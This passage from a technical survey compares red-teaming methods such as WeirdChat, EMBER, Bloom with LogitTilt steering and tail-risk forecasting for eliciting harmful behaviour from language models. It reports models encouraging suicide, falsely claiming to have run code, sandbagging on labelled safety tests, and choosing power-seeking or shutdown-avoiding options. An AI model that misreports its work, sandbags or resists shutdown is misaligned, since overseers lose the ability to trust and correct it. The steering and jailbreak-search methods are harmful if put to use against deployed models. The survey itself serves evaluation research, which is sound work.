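where *μ* is the average for all candidates and *κ* sets the strength of the adjustment. With invented values of *μ* = −20 and *κ* = 6, a candidate with two successes in 32 responses and an average of −5 gets −16.3. A candidate with 30 successes in 32 and an average of −10 gets −11.7. Without the adjustment, two lucky responses would put the first candidate ahead. An evolutionary search would then waste effort on variations of it.

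After the target responds, the judge model, Gemma 4 31B, answers a rubric of yes/no questions. For the ritual, the questions might be whether the response describes an injury and whether it recommends that injury to the user. The researchers developed each rubric by running the search with a draft version and labeling the transcripts it found. When the judge disagreed with a person's label, an LLM agent revised the rubric. The researchers repeated this until the judge's labels consistently matched the human labels.

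This process should be good at removing false alarms, because the search brings them to the reviewers. It is probably worse at correcting misses, because reviewers would seldom see a response that the draft judge wrongly rejected.

Gemma 4 31B is also one of the six targets. If it can't recognize some kind of advice as dangerous, it may both give that advice as a target and miss it as a judge, so the catalog would understate Gemma's problems. When Xun and colleagues reused two of the rubrics, they also used Gemma as the judge, but had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol review every response Gemma flagged and counted only those it confirmed. This second review removes false positives but can't recover responses that Gemma missed.

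A prompt can also elicit a behavior by luck. If a search tries a million prompts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, about ten will succeed, though they are no more dangerous than the rest. After grouping similar prompts into patterns, Chowdhury and colleagues therefore sampled many more responses from the target to estimate how often the behavior occurs. A prompt that succeeded by luck will almost always score zero in this test. For the ritual, the same step shows whether Nemotron gives such instructions regularly or only occasionally.

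Finally, a language model ranked the entries by how surprising or potentially dangerous they were, and the researchers assigned each pattern an Elo score. Chess organizations use Elo scores to rate players from the results of their games. On the usual scale, the expected chance that entry A beats entry B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* is an entry's score. A lead of 200 points gives a chance of about 76%. The scores help readers find striking entries among more than 1,300, but they don't measure danger alone. A harmless oddity can get a high score because it is surprising.

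### Entries from harmless to dangerous

Chowdhury and colleagues cite making up the user's name as an example of a relatively benign behavior. In other entries, the model makes false claims about itself, such as denying that it is an AI or claiming to have a physical body. When Xun and colleagues asked their small test model how to excel in life without being genetically gifted, about 1 response in 1,200 stated as fact that the model had a body or sensory experiences. The same question also led the model to encourage suicide, though less often. The question had not been optimized to elicit either behavior.

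DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English whether it would be right to sacrifice one passenger in an overcrowded lifeboat to save the others. The response starts a reasonable analysis of the question. In the 2023 experiments with GPT-2, many of the apparent language switches were only English words that began with a French fragment. That explanation doesn't apply here, because the prompt is a complete English text and the response is fluent Russian. The prompt has labeled sections for the scenario and the task, so it looks more like a developer's template than a casual message.

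Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. A programmer who believes the claim may rely on test results that don't exist. The behavior is easy to miss, since the unmodified model scored at most 1 out of 100 for it on the 50 prompts Kane and colleagues used for testing.

In another entry, a user who has spent three hours scrubbing the kitchen floor asks Inkling for a good grout cleaner. Inkling recommends baking soda and hydrogen peroxide, then makes a sexual advance. The user's description of the work contains several phrases with a possible double meaning, which may be why this prompt succeeded. It's still a question about cleaning, and most people who wrote it would find the response disturbing. (The prompt is in the catalog, but Chowdhury and colleagues took the response they print from a separate notebook.)

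The most dangerous of the highlighted cases also involves Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A seriously ill user describes the burden his care places on his family and asks how he can give them their lives back. The model tells him to end his life, then in the same response gives a crisis line number and explains that feeling like a burden is a common symptom of depression. A judge that only checked for a crisis line would probably pass this response. The rubric uses separate questions, so the encouragement counts regardless of what follows it.

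The prompt in this case is leading. It emphasizes the financial damage and asks for a "final piece of advice", so the average user is unlikely to send anything like it. But a person in despair might, and the consequences could be fatal.

### Searches that found nothing

Kane and colleagues report that the WeirdChat search failed to elicit two behaviors from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In roughly one million attempts, it found no prompts that made the model lash out at the user in anger, and in roughly 920,000 attempts, it found none that made the model recommend hard drugs.

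If a million independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the average success rate of such attempts is below about 3 in a million. This limit applies only to the kind of prompts the search tried, so the model could still have a trigger that the search had no realistic chance of reaching.

Kane and colleagues compared these results with a method that doesn't require finding the trigger. They fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of each behavior, but updated only a random fraction of the weights in a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. They hypothesized that a model with a hidden tendency needs fewer adjustable weights to start showing it openly. They divided the judge's score after this limited training by the score after training the whole adapter.

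| Behavior | Result of the WeirdChat search | Relative score when training 5% of the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have run code | Found prompts | 0.64 |
| Lashing out in anger | None in about 1,000,000 attempts | 0.00 |
| Recommending hard drugs | None in about 920,000 attempts | 0.00 |

Lashing out first appeared when the researchers trained 10% of the adapter, with a relative score of 0.24. Recommending hard drugs first appeared at 15%, with a relative score of 0.11. These results agree with the search and make it somewhat more likely that the model really lacks a strong tendency toward either behavior.

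The experiment covers only three behaviors on one model, though, with no second model for comparison. Claiming to have run code might be easier for any model to learn than insulting people, because the claim fits the tone of an ordinary helpful answer. Different models also wrote the training examples, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing those about code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the others. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often their method gives wrong answers. The method also can't show which prompts trigger a behavior, so a developer who gets a positive result would still need to search for them.

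### Testing new versions and comparing models

Companies often build products on open-weight models, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that developers use WeirdChat to see what failures they might inherit. A developer could also run the catalog's prompts on every new version of a model as a regression test, to check whether old problems have returned or remain unfixed. If a prompt triggers the behavior in nearly every response, a few responses are enough to check for it, but if the rate is 1%, the developer needs about 300 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

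Like other fixed lists of test prompts, the catalog will probably reveal fewer failures in newer models, especially if developers train on it. A model could learn to handle the ritual request and still give the same advice when the wording changes.

The catalog is hard to use for ranking models. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 10,000 prompts, but on different ones. If a search finds the first model's 100 failures and a tester runs those prompts on both models, the first fails on all of them and the second on none, even though both fail equally often overall. A fair comparison needs prompts that weren't chosen for failing on one of the models, or an equally thorough search on each. Counting patterns per model has a similar problem, since the catalog may list more for one model only because the search worked better on it.

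The number of patterns also depends on how the researchers grouped prompts. If they had required the prompts in a group to be more similar, they would have counted more patterns in the same transcripts.

### Studying why the behaviors occur

Chowdhury and colleagues say they don't have good explanations for the Russian response or the encouragement of suicide. They suggest testing which parts of a prompt trigger a behavior, tracing the behavior to training data, and examining the model with interpretability tools. Because the targets have open weights, outside researchers can sample from the same models and inspect their activations. Tracing a behavior to training data will often be harder, because developers can publish a model's weights without its training data.

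Such studies need to compare the successful transcripts with cases where the behavior did not occur. A researcher who reads only conversations in which a model recommends self-harm may conclude that an emotional tone is the cause, even though thousands of equally emotional prompts get safe answers. The resampled rates help with this comparison, as do small prompt changes that make the behavior disappear.

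The catalog also covers only behaviors that a single user prompt can elicit. Kane and colleagues cite a finding that Gemma 3 27B, an earlier Google model, reliably expresses apparent emotional distress, but only after several exchanges with the user. A search limited to one prompt and one response could easily miss this behavior, however many prompts it used.

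## What each search costs

The two WeirdChat searches that found nothing used nearly two million attempts in total, all on one model. Few testers could run that many for every behavior they want to check. Other methods use far fewer attempts, but some need a long training run before they produce any prompts, and some need access to the target that outside testers don't have.

### Access, queries and computing time

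ARCA, the 2023 token-swapping search, needs the target model's gradients. Training an investigator on exact strings or with the propensity bound needs only token probabilities, and CALM needs only text.

Researchers often compare searches by the number of queries to the target, but some queries take far more computing than others. For example, ARCA can search for a three-token prompt that leads to a fixed three-token output. At each prompt position, it computes 32 gradients and tests 32 candidates, so a search that fails after 50 passes over the prompt has run the target 9,600 times, on only six tokens each time. A chatbot's 128-token reply counts as one query, but the target runs once for each token. The whole ARCA search takes about as much computing as several hundred such replies from the same model.

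### Learning before the search or during it

Huang and colleagues sort search methods into three families by how they use the target's responses. Methods based on prior knowledge, such as a fixed list of test questions or a language model that writes prompts from instructions alone, don't use them. Offline methods learn from the target's responses to prompts from another source, such as a collection of user messages. Online methods send their own prompts to the target and use the responses to write better prompts. Li and colleagues' investigators use an offline method in their supervised stage and an online method in their DPO stage.

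The study compares the families on three tasks:

- **Self-affirmation.** The target has answered a question correctly, and the user insists that it was wrong. The search succeeds if the target then says it made a mistake. There are 73 conversations.
- **Inference memory.** The user has mentioned a preference or restriction, and the search succeeds if the target later ignores it. There are 20 conversations.
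- **Jailbreaking.** The search tries to make the target produce or endorse each of AdvBench's 574 harmful sentences.

In one of the memory conversations, the user had mentioned a shellfish allergy. The investigator asked for easy seafood dishes to make at home, and Qwen3-8B first suggested garlic butter shrimp.

The online method, EMBER, uses a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, as the investigator. At each training step, the investigator makes 32 attempts per conversation, and in each attempt it writes a short description of its strategy before writing the message. In a two-turn version, the target replies to the first message before the investigator writes the second, and the reward at the end applies to both messages. The offline method trains the same model with Li and colleagues' supervised method, using 140,000 WildChat conversations. The table gives success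 rates averaged over five targets with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Method | Family | Self-affirmation | Inference memory | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test cases | Prior knowledge | 4.4% | 25.0% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B with instructions | Prior knowledge | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | Offline | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| EMBER, one turn | Online | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
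| EMBER, two turns | Online | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

The headline rates of 45%, 19% and 77% come from the better EMBER version for each target, and a tester can't know in advance which version that will be. Running both takes about three times as many queries as running the one-turn version alone, because each two-turn attempt queries the target twice.

On inference memory, the published test cases did better on average than either version of EMBER. They succeeded 35% to 40% of the time on the three smaller targets but only 5% on the two larger ones, where EMBER did better. So the claim that fixed lists find few or no failures holds for self-affirmation on every target except the oldest, but for memory only on the larger targets. These differences are uncertain because, with 20 conversations, a single conversation changes the success rate by five percentage points.

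EMBER also trains on the same 73 self-affirmation conversations it is scored on. This is reasonable if the goal is to find failures in those conversations, but its 41.8% score may overstate how well the investigator would do on new ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained investigators on a single conversation each and tested them on all 73. The average success rate was about 30%, but it varied widely depending on the training conversation.

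Huang and colleagues report that these online searches take a few thousand queries per task. Their listed settings imply about 7,000 queries for the one-turn version of self-affirmation (73 conversations, three passes and 32 attempts each) and about 1,900 for memory. The self-affirmation search requires access to token probabilities because its reward uses the probability of phrases such as "I made a mistake". The memory search needs only the target's text replies, which a judge model reads to determine the reward.

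A larger investigator didn't help. On three targets, investigators with 8 billion parameters averaged 49% on self-affirmation, against 52% for those with 4 billion. Having the investigator write its strategy first raised the success rate on one target from about 40% to almost 80% in one set of runs. Longer conversations made the search less efficient, possibly because it is harder to work out which message led to a success.

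The main drawback is that each online investigator tends to settle on one pattern. Against Qwen3-8B, every one-turn prompt accused the target of mixing up two concepts and told it to acknowledge its mistake, so the many successes produced by thousands of queries were essentially a single discovery. The offline investigator succeeded less often but wrote more varied prompts. Training several investigators on different conversations also increased variety, though each extra investigator needs its own queries.

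### When training an investigator pays for itself

Suppose a fresh search costs *C* for each behavior. Training an investigator costs *T* once, and using it then costs *c* per behavior. For *N* behaviors, the fresh searches cost *NC* in total and the investigator costs *T* + *Nc*. The two are equal when

$$N^* = \frac{T}{C - c}$$

For more than *N\** behaviors, the investigator is cheaper. If *c* is as large as *C*, training never pays off.

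The multi-turn study has figures for both sides. The offline investigator needs 140,000 target responses for training, while a fresh EMBER search on self-affirmation takes about 7,000 queries. Both methods then have to try their finished prompts on the target, but that number is the same for both and cancels out. The break-even point is

$$N^* = \frac{140{,}000}{7{,}000} = 20 \text{ behaviors}$$

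It rises to about 73 when *C* is the memory task's 1,900 queries. Huang and colleagues' rougher estimate is that offline training could become more efficient with over 100 test objectives.

These calculations assume that both methods work equally well, but on self-affirmation the offline investigator succeeded about a quarter as often as one-turn EMBER. If we compare cost per failure found, the break-even point rises from 20 behaviors like this one to about 80. On the memory task, the offline investigator found nothing, so no number of similar behaviors would justify its training.

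The formula also assumes a single target. A developer who releases a new version may have to spend *T* again, because an investigator learns the weaknesses of the model it trained against. When the researchers tried three EMBER investigators on each other's targets, the one trained against Llama-3.1-8B transferred best and the one trained against Mistral transferred worst. The more successful an investigator was on its own target, the worse it transferred. With only three investigators, this could be a coincidence, but some may have learned quirks of one model while others learned more general ways to pressure a chatbot.

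So training an investigator model mostly suits organizations that check the same model for a long list of behaviors. Li and colleagues' misconceptions task alone had 3,600 items. An outside researcher worried about one behavior would do better to run a new search for it.

### Searching without any training

Skapars and Manino, of the University of Manchester, describe a fresh search that trains nothing in *BLOOM WILT*. It extends Bloom, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic that needs only a short description of a behavior. Bloom gives the work to an auditor, a language model that follows instructions, in four stages:

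1. The auditor explains what the behavior consists of and why it matters.
2. It invents a varied set of scenarios in which a chatbot might show the behavior.
3. It plays the user in each scenario and holds a conversation with the target.
4. It scores each conversation from 0 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behavior.

Bloom can hold several conversations for the same scenario and keep the highest-scoring one, but the result of one conversation has no effect on the next. WILT (With Input iteration and Logit Tilting) changes the third stage in two ways.

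The first change lets the auditor revise its strategy between conversations. Before each new attempt at a scenario, the auditor reads its last three conversations and every earlier strategy with its score. Its instructions are to build on the best attempt so far, return to that attempt if the latest one did worse, and make small changes after a high score and bigger ones after a low score. It then writes a new strategy and an opening message. The scenario and the target's weights stay the same. This part of the method needs only text from the target.

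The second change, LogitTilt, affects how software samples the target's replies. At every token, the target runs twice. One run sees the ordinary conversation *x*. The other also sees a system prompt *s* that tells the target to show the behavior, and a short phrase *π* that starts its reply in that direction. LogitTilt then draws the next token *v* from a mixture of the two distributions:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(v) \;\propto\; p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \; p(v \mid s, x, \pi, y_{<t})^{\beta}$$

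Here *y*₍<*t*₎ is the reply so far, and *β* sets the strength of the steering. At *β* = 0, the target replies as usual. The formula multiplies the two probabilities, so it favors tokens that are plausible in both runs. A floor rules out any token with a probability below 1 in 10,000 in the ordinary run.

The following example uses invented numbers, with *β* = 1.5 and three possible next words in a reply to an unhappy user.

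| Next word | Ordinary run | Run with the instruction | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to support | 90% | 10% | 63% |
| Could lead either way | 9.995% | 30% | 37% |
| Openly harmful | 0.005% | 60% | 0% (below the floor) |

The instructed run alone would usually pick the openly harmful word, which the target would almost never use in ordinary conversation. The mixture makes the ambiguous word nearly four times as likely instead. Over a whole reply, many small shifts like this can add up to harmful advice in the target's usual tone.

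### The comparison at equal computing time

Skapars and Manino compared WILT with other methods for finding encouragement of self-harm in Qwen3.5-4B. Each method had 100 three-turn scenarios, and all methods except the one in the table's first row had about the same computing time. "Behavior presence" is the average judge score as a percentage of the maximum, so 51% doesn't mean that about half of the conversations showed the behavior. When a method produced several conversations for a scenario, the researchers generally kept the one with the best score, subject to a limit on how improbable the replies could be on average.

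| Method | What it changes | Behavior presence |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one conversation per scenario | Nothing | 23.5% |
| Bloom, best of eight conversations | Nothing | 51.0% |
| BEAST-in, a search for extra tokens to add to the user's message | Prompt | 31.7% |
| FLRT, a similar search that can also delete or replace tokens | Prompt | 33.5% |
| Strategy revision alone | Prompt | 66.2% |
| BEAST-out, a token search over the reply | Reply | 51.3% |
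| A fixed boost for words related to the behavior | Reply | 64.7% |
| LogitTilt alone | Reply | 99.5% |
| WILT | Both | 100.0% |

Both searches for extra prompt tokens did worse than holding eight ordinary conversations. This suggests that token-by-token search is a poor use of computing when the goal is a realistic conversation, but the test isn't conclusive. The researchers had to adapt both methods to Bloom, and they ran FLRT without the gradients and fine-tuned model that its original version uses.

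A tester who can only read the target's text could use strategy revision, which gained 15 points over Bloom without using more computing time. Almost all the rest of the gain comes from LogitTilt, which needs the target's full next-token probabilities. On this behavior, LogitTilt with a single reply per scenario scored about as well as ordinary Bloom with 24 replies (eight attempts of three turns each).

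The main evaluation covers four targets with roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters and eight behaviors, including political bias, dangerous medical advice and bringing up goblins for no reason. WILT scored higher than the best-of-eight version of Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations. Qwen3.5-4B appeared safer than Llama-3.2-3B by more than 30 points on self-harm, medical advice and reinforcing delusions under ordinary Bloom, but the two were about equally bad under WILT. Gemma-4-E4B was the most resistant on several behaviors, and no method raised its score for self-harm encouragement above 50%. It sometimes refused even when instructed to show the behavior, which leaves LogitTilt with little to mix in.

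For each combination of behavior and target, a best-of-eight run takes about 50 minutes on two workstation GPUs, or 1.7 GPU-hours, and WILT takes about the same. But WILT also needs a suitable *β* for each combination. To find it, the researchers tried up to eight nonzero values on 15 separate scenarios. If each trial had three turns and five attempts, as in the final runs, this tuning could take 1,800 replies, more than the 1,500 in a final run. They often stopped early, but the comparison at equal computing time apparently leaves the tuning out.

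Training an investigator is harder to justify when a fresh search takes little compute. Suppose training takes 300 GPU-hours and the investigator then takes 0.2 GPU-hours per behavior (all figures here are invented). If a fresh search takes 1.7 GPU-hours per behavior, the two methods use the same total compute at 200 behaviors, and the investigator uses less beyond that. If a fresh search takes 15.2 GPU-hours, the totals are equal at 20 behaviors.

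### Steered replies and the target's own behavior

A tester who reads a harmful LogitTilt reply can't assume users will ever see one like it, because it came from a mixture in which one part had instructions to misbehave. In the invented example, the mixture picks the ambiguous word 3.7 times as often as the target would alone. If a reply depends on ten such choices, the mixture produces that combination about 430,000 times as often as the target.

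*BLOOM WILT* argues that these replies are realistic by measuring how probable their tokens are when the target runs normally. For self-harm encouragement on Qwen3.5-4B, the geometric mean probability per token was 37.1% with LogitTilt and 27.5% for the best of eight Bloom conversations. By this measure, the steered replies are more plausible than ordinary ones.

A biased coin shows why that conclusion can be wrong. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. Each toss in that sequence has a probability of 60%, whereas the tosses in a typical sequence, with about 60 heads and 40 tails, have a geometric mean probability of 51%. But the chance of getting 100 heads is only about 1 in 10^22. Typical sequences are individually less probable, but there are vastly more of them. Similarly, a harmful reply can consist of fairly probable tokens and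 still belong to a very rare kind of reply.

Part of LogitTilt's advantage on this measure is also unrelated to the behavior. Multiplying two similar distributions makes the most likely tokens even more likely, much as lowering the sampling temperature would. When the researchers corrected for this, the geometric mean fell to 31.7% and behavior presence to 97.6%. Both results are still good, but the drop shows that sampling settings alone can raise the plausibility score.

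Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Skapars and Manino gave LogitTilt and the unsteered target the same user messages. They counted how many unsteered replies they had to sample for the highest-scoring one to match, on average, the score of a single steered reply. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behavior, with a median of 48.5, and was highest for self-harm encouragement on Qwen3.5-4B. So the target alone can produce replies that score as high, at rates that would matter for a widely used product.

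The real number could be larger, because the highest of 898 scores is more likely than a single score to be a judge's mistake. The ordinary replies that eventually scored high also differed from the ones LogitTilt had produced. A developer could learn something from these counts about how often the behavior occurs, but the steered replies may be the wrong examples for studying how the target goes wrong.

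The test also covers only one reply, while the main results come from conversations with three. Each steered reply stays in the conversation and influences the next. If it took 100 ordinary samples to match each reply, the target would produce all three in a row in only about one in a million conversations.

A tester could measure this problem directly, with no additional queries. The mixture is a proposal distribution, and LogitTilt already calculates each token's probability under both the mixture and the target. Dividing the first probability by the second for each token, then multiplying these ratios across a reply, gives the factor by which steering made that reply more common.

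### A plan for one model that answers many questions

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (July 2026) proposes using far more compute for training, in the hope that each later search will need very little. He would train a single oversight model on a huge number of experiments on one target. This model would then help people turn questions about the target into tests and find inputs that produce a particular result.

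Each experiment is a short Python program that does something to the target, measures the effect and records the results. One example concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse when it recognizes a test. The program takes a description of a type of task and generates matching tasks. It runs the target on them with and without a label marking them as a safety evaluation, and a judge rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10. The program records the task description and whether the unlabeled answers scored more than 1.5 points higher on average.

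The oversight model would learn to predict any of the recorded values from the others. To look for sandbagging, a tester would fix the result and ask for the input:

$$x \sim p(x \mid \text{gap} > 1.5)$$

Here *x* is the task description. Li and colleagues' investigators already sample a prompt given a response in this way. Steinhardt wants to extend this method to other kinds of inputs and measurements, including fine-tuning the target or altering its activations. Transluce lists an August 2026 post, *Scaling Laws for Exact String Elicitation*, in the same research program.

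This is still a plan. Steinhardt sets out stages for testing whether the approach works and expects many details to change. In the break-even formula, *T* would probably be much larger than for any investigator so far, and at least part of it would apply to only one target. But *c* could be as low as the compute needed to draw a few samples and run the program to check them.

Rare behaviors would remain difficult. If only one experiment in a million shows a behavior, the training data will contain very few inputs that cause it. The plan adds reinforcement learning for such cases, but the rewards would again be nearly always zero unless the model's earlier training gives it good first guesses.

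Steinhardt also argues that the training data can never be wrong, because it records what each program output. But the sandbagging program's output depends on a judge model, so an accurate record can still contain the judge's errors. If the judge underrates short answers, for example, the oversight model will learn to find tasks on which the label makes answers shorter.

### The methods side by side

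Most of the results in the last column can't be compared with each other, because the targets, behaviors and definitions of success differ. Only results with the same letter come from the same experiment. Results marked A are average success rates on self-affirmation, and results marked B are average judge scores for self-harm encouragement on Qwen3.5-4B.

| Method | Access to the target | Upfront cost | Cost per behavior | Best evidence |
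|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | Gradients | None | A new search for each output, 2 to 12 seconds on average when it succeeds | 58% of the three-token toxic outputs that any tested method reached on GPT-2 |
| Investigator with SFT and DPO | Token probabilities during training | About 110,000 target responses, then DPO | 25 prompts | 98% of 50 harmful requests on Llama-3.1 8B |
| Investigator with the propensity bound | Token probabilities during training | One training run on several behaviors | Prompts from the trained investigator | 60.0% and 62.8% on held-out behaviors for two targets |
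| CALM | Text only | None | About 15,000 queries, including training | Over 80% on toxic completions for Llama-3-8B |
| Offline investigator from the multi-turn study | Text only | 140,000 target responses | Prompts from the trained investigator | 10.4% (A) |
| EMBER, one turn | Token probabilities or text, depending on the reward | None | About 7,000 queries, including training | 41.8% (A) |
| WeirdChat searches | Text only, or internals for the white-box search | None | About a million attempts in the searches that failed | More than 1,300 patterns in six models |
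| Bloom with strategy revision | Text only | None | About 50 minutes on two GPUs | 66.2% (B) |
| WILT | Token probabilities | None | About 50 minutes on two GPUs, plus tuning | 100.0% (B) |
| Planned oversight model | Weights for some experiments | Probably very large | A few samples and a run of the program | None yet |

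## Estimating how often a behavior occurs in use

None of these search methods measures how often users will see a behavior. A behavior can be rare in use because the prompts that can produce it seldom do, or because people seldom write those prompts. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot receives a billion queries, and two kinds of prompt can lead it to give the same harmful advice.

| | Leading prompt | Ordinary prompt |
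|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability | 50% | 0.01% |
| Share of all queries | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Number among a billion queries | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected harmful responses | 5 | 100 |

The ordinary prompt causes 20 times as much harm, although each response to it is 5,000 times less likely to show the behavior. It is also harder to catch, because a tester who samples 1,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of seeing the behavior.

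If *u(x)* is the share of user queries that consist of prompt *x*, the share of all responses that show the behavior is

$$\sum_x u(x)\, p_{\text{elicit}}(x)$$

A search looks for prompts with a high elicitation probability, regardless of *u(x)*. Li and colleagues' training objective does include the probability of the prompt as text, but that is only a rough guide to how often people write the prompt.

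Even a very small *u(x)* can involve many people. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, that is at least 700,000 people a week.

### Why an investigator's success rate is a different quantity

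Li and colleagues' 98% success rate is a share of harmful requests, and the 41.8% rate for one-turn EMBER is an average over test conversations. Both rates would stay the same if the successful prompts became a thousand times more common in real use, so neither measures how often users encounter the behavior.

In principle, a tester could correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each of the investigator's prompts by *u(x)* divided by the probability that the investigator writes it. But nobody knows *u(x)* for individual prompts. Weighting also can't account for kinds of prompt that the investigator never writes.

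This is also why a success rate gives little information about other triggers. If a developer trained Qwen3-8B to resist the one accusation that its EMBER investigator kept making, the investigator's success rate could fall to zero while many other prompts still worked. Jones and colleagues describe these problems as false positives, where optimization finds cases too rare to ever come up in practice, and false negatives, where it misses a behavior by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping at a suboptimal solution.

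### Forecasting from a small sample

The forecasting study of February 2025, by Erik Jones and co-authors at Anthropic, the Mila institute in Quebec and UC Berkeley, starts from a sample of queries instead of a search. The researchers measure how dangerous each query is, then use the most dangerous ones to predict what a much larger number of queries would contain. The method has five steps:

1. Draw *m* test queries from the same source as the queries the deployed model will receive.
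2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query.
3. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* should reach, and convert it back into a probability.

The conversion in step 3 stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so a straight line can never predict a probability above 1. The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions, whatever the distribution of the individual values. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the share of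 values above a high threshold shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises. If *S(ψ)* is the share of queries with a score above *ψ*, then for large *ψ*

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where *a* is negative. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* should exceed, and reversing the conversion gives the elicitation probability:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

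(The paper prints a minus sign before *b* in the first formula, but its previous line implies a plus.) Combining the two formulas shows how the danger grows with scale:

$$-\log Q_p(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

So the negative log probability of the most dangerous query falls as a power of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with language model scaling laws, in which a model's average log loss falls as a power of the computing power used to train it. Drawing more queries and keeping the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimization, so they expected a similar pattern.

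### A forecast from 1,000 queries to a million

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, the tenth most dangerous has 1 in 100 million, and the eight between them lie exactly on the line. Fitting the line gives *a* = −8.0 and *b* = −27.9. For a million queries, log *n* is 13.8, so

$$Q_\psi(10^6) = -\frac{13.8 - 27.9}{-8.0} \approx -1.76, \qquad Q_p(10^6) = e^{-e^{1.76}} \approx 0.003$$

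| Number of queries | −log *p* | Score *ψ* | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 18.4 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10.4 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 7.8 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5.8 | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by 0.75, where *p* is the probability of a harmful response to the riskiest query. The developer has seen no harmful response, and no query tested has more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, but the developer should expect a million queries to include one that produces a harmful response about 0.3% of the time.

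Small errors in the slope change the forecast a lot over this distance. Only ten queries determine the factor of 0.75. If it were 0.70, the forecast would be about 1 in 110, and if it were 0.80, the forecast would be about 1 in 1,200.

Jones and colleagues call this forecast the worst-query risk and use the same line to predict two other quantities. The behavior frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold. In this example, about one query in 1.7 billion exceeds a threshold of 10%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers every query once. For a million queries, it is roughly 3% here, ten times the chance from the most dangerous query alone, because many less dangerous queries add to it. The researchers also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely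 to produce a bad response.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The misuse experiments covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit instructions. The researchers removed queries that contained a key term from the answer. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

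The researchers mostly measured the probability of one short harmful sentence. These probabilities are tiny, so they used the probability of one informative word, given the words before it in the sentence, as the behavior's frequency. An attacker could exploit that word's probability only by writing the start of the target's reply.

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers combined these with 107 two-option questions about whether the target model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They forecast how likely the target would be to choose the misaligned option under the most dangerous system prompt.

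For comparison, the researchers also fitted a bell curve to all the scores and extended it (the log-normal method). The table shows the average factor by which each method's estimates were off, calculated from the paper's average log errors.

| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk from 1,000 queries | 20 | 300 |
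| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices, behavior frequency | 11 | 13,000 |

The tail method clearly does better, but its average miss, a factor of 50, is still large. For misuse, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Raising the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the average miss by a factor of almost five. The researchers also forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, and 86% of those misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

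Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. For misuse, the tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

The errors for misaligned choices are small partly because the task was easier. Some of the test prompts already made the misaligned option more likely than not, so its probability had little room to rise. When none of them did, the tail method was off by a factor of about 1.5 and the log-normal method by about 1.9. The two methods did about equally well on averages over sets of ten questions. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match what it does when it can respond freely.

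In the most realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key term anywhere. Forecasts of the worst-query risk for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst was off by a factor of about 3. When a query with a risk above 50% appeared only in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. However, counting a key term is a crude test, since a refusal or a safety warning could also contain it.

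### Queries that the test sample leaves out

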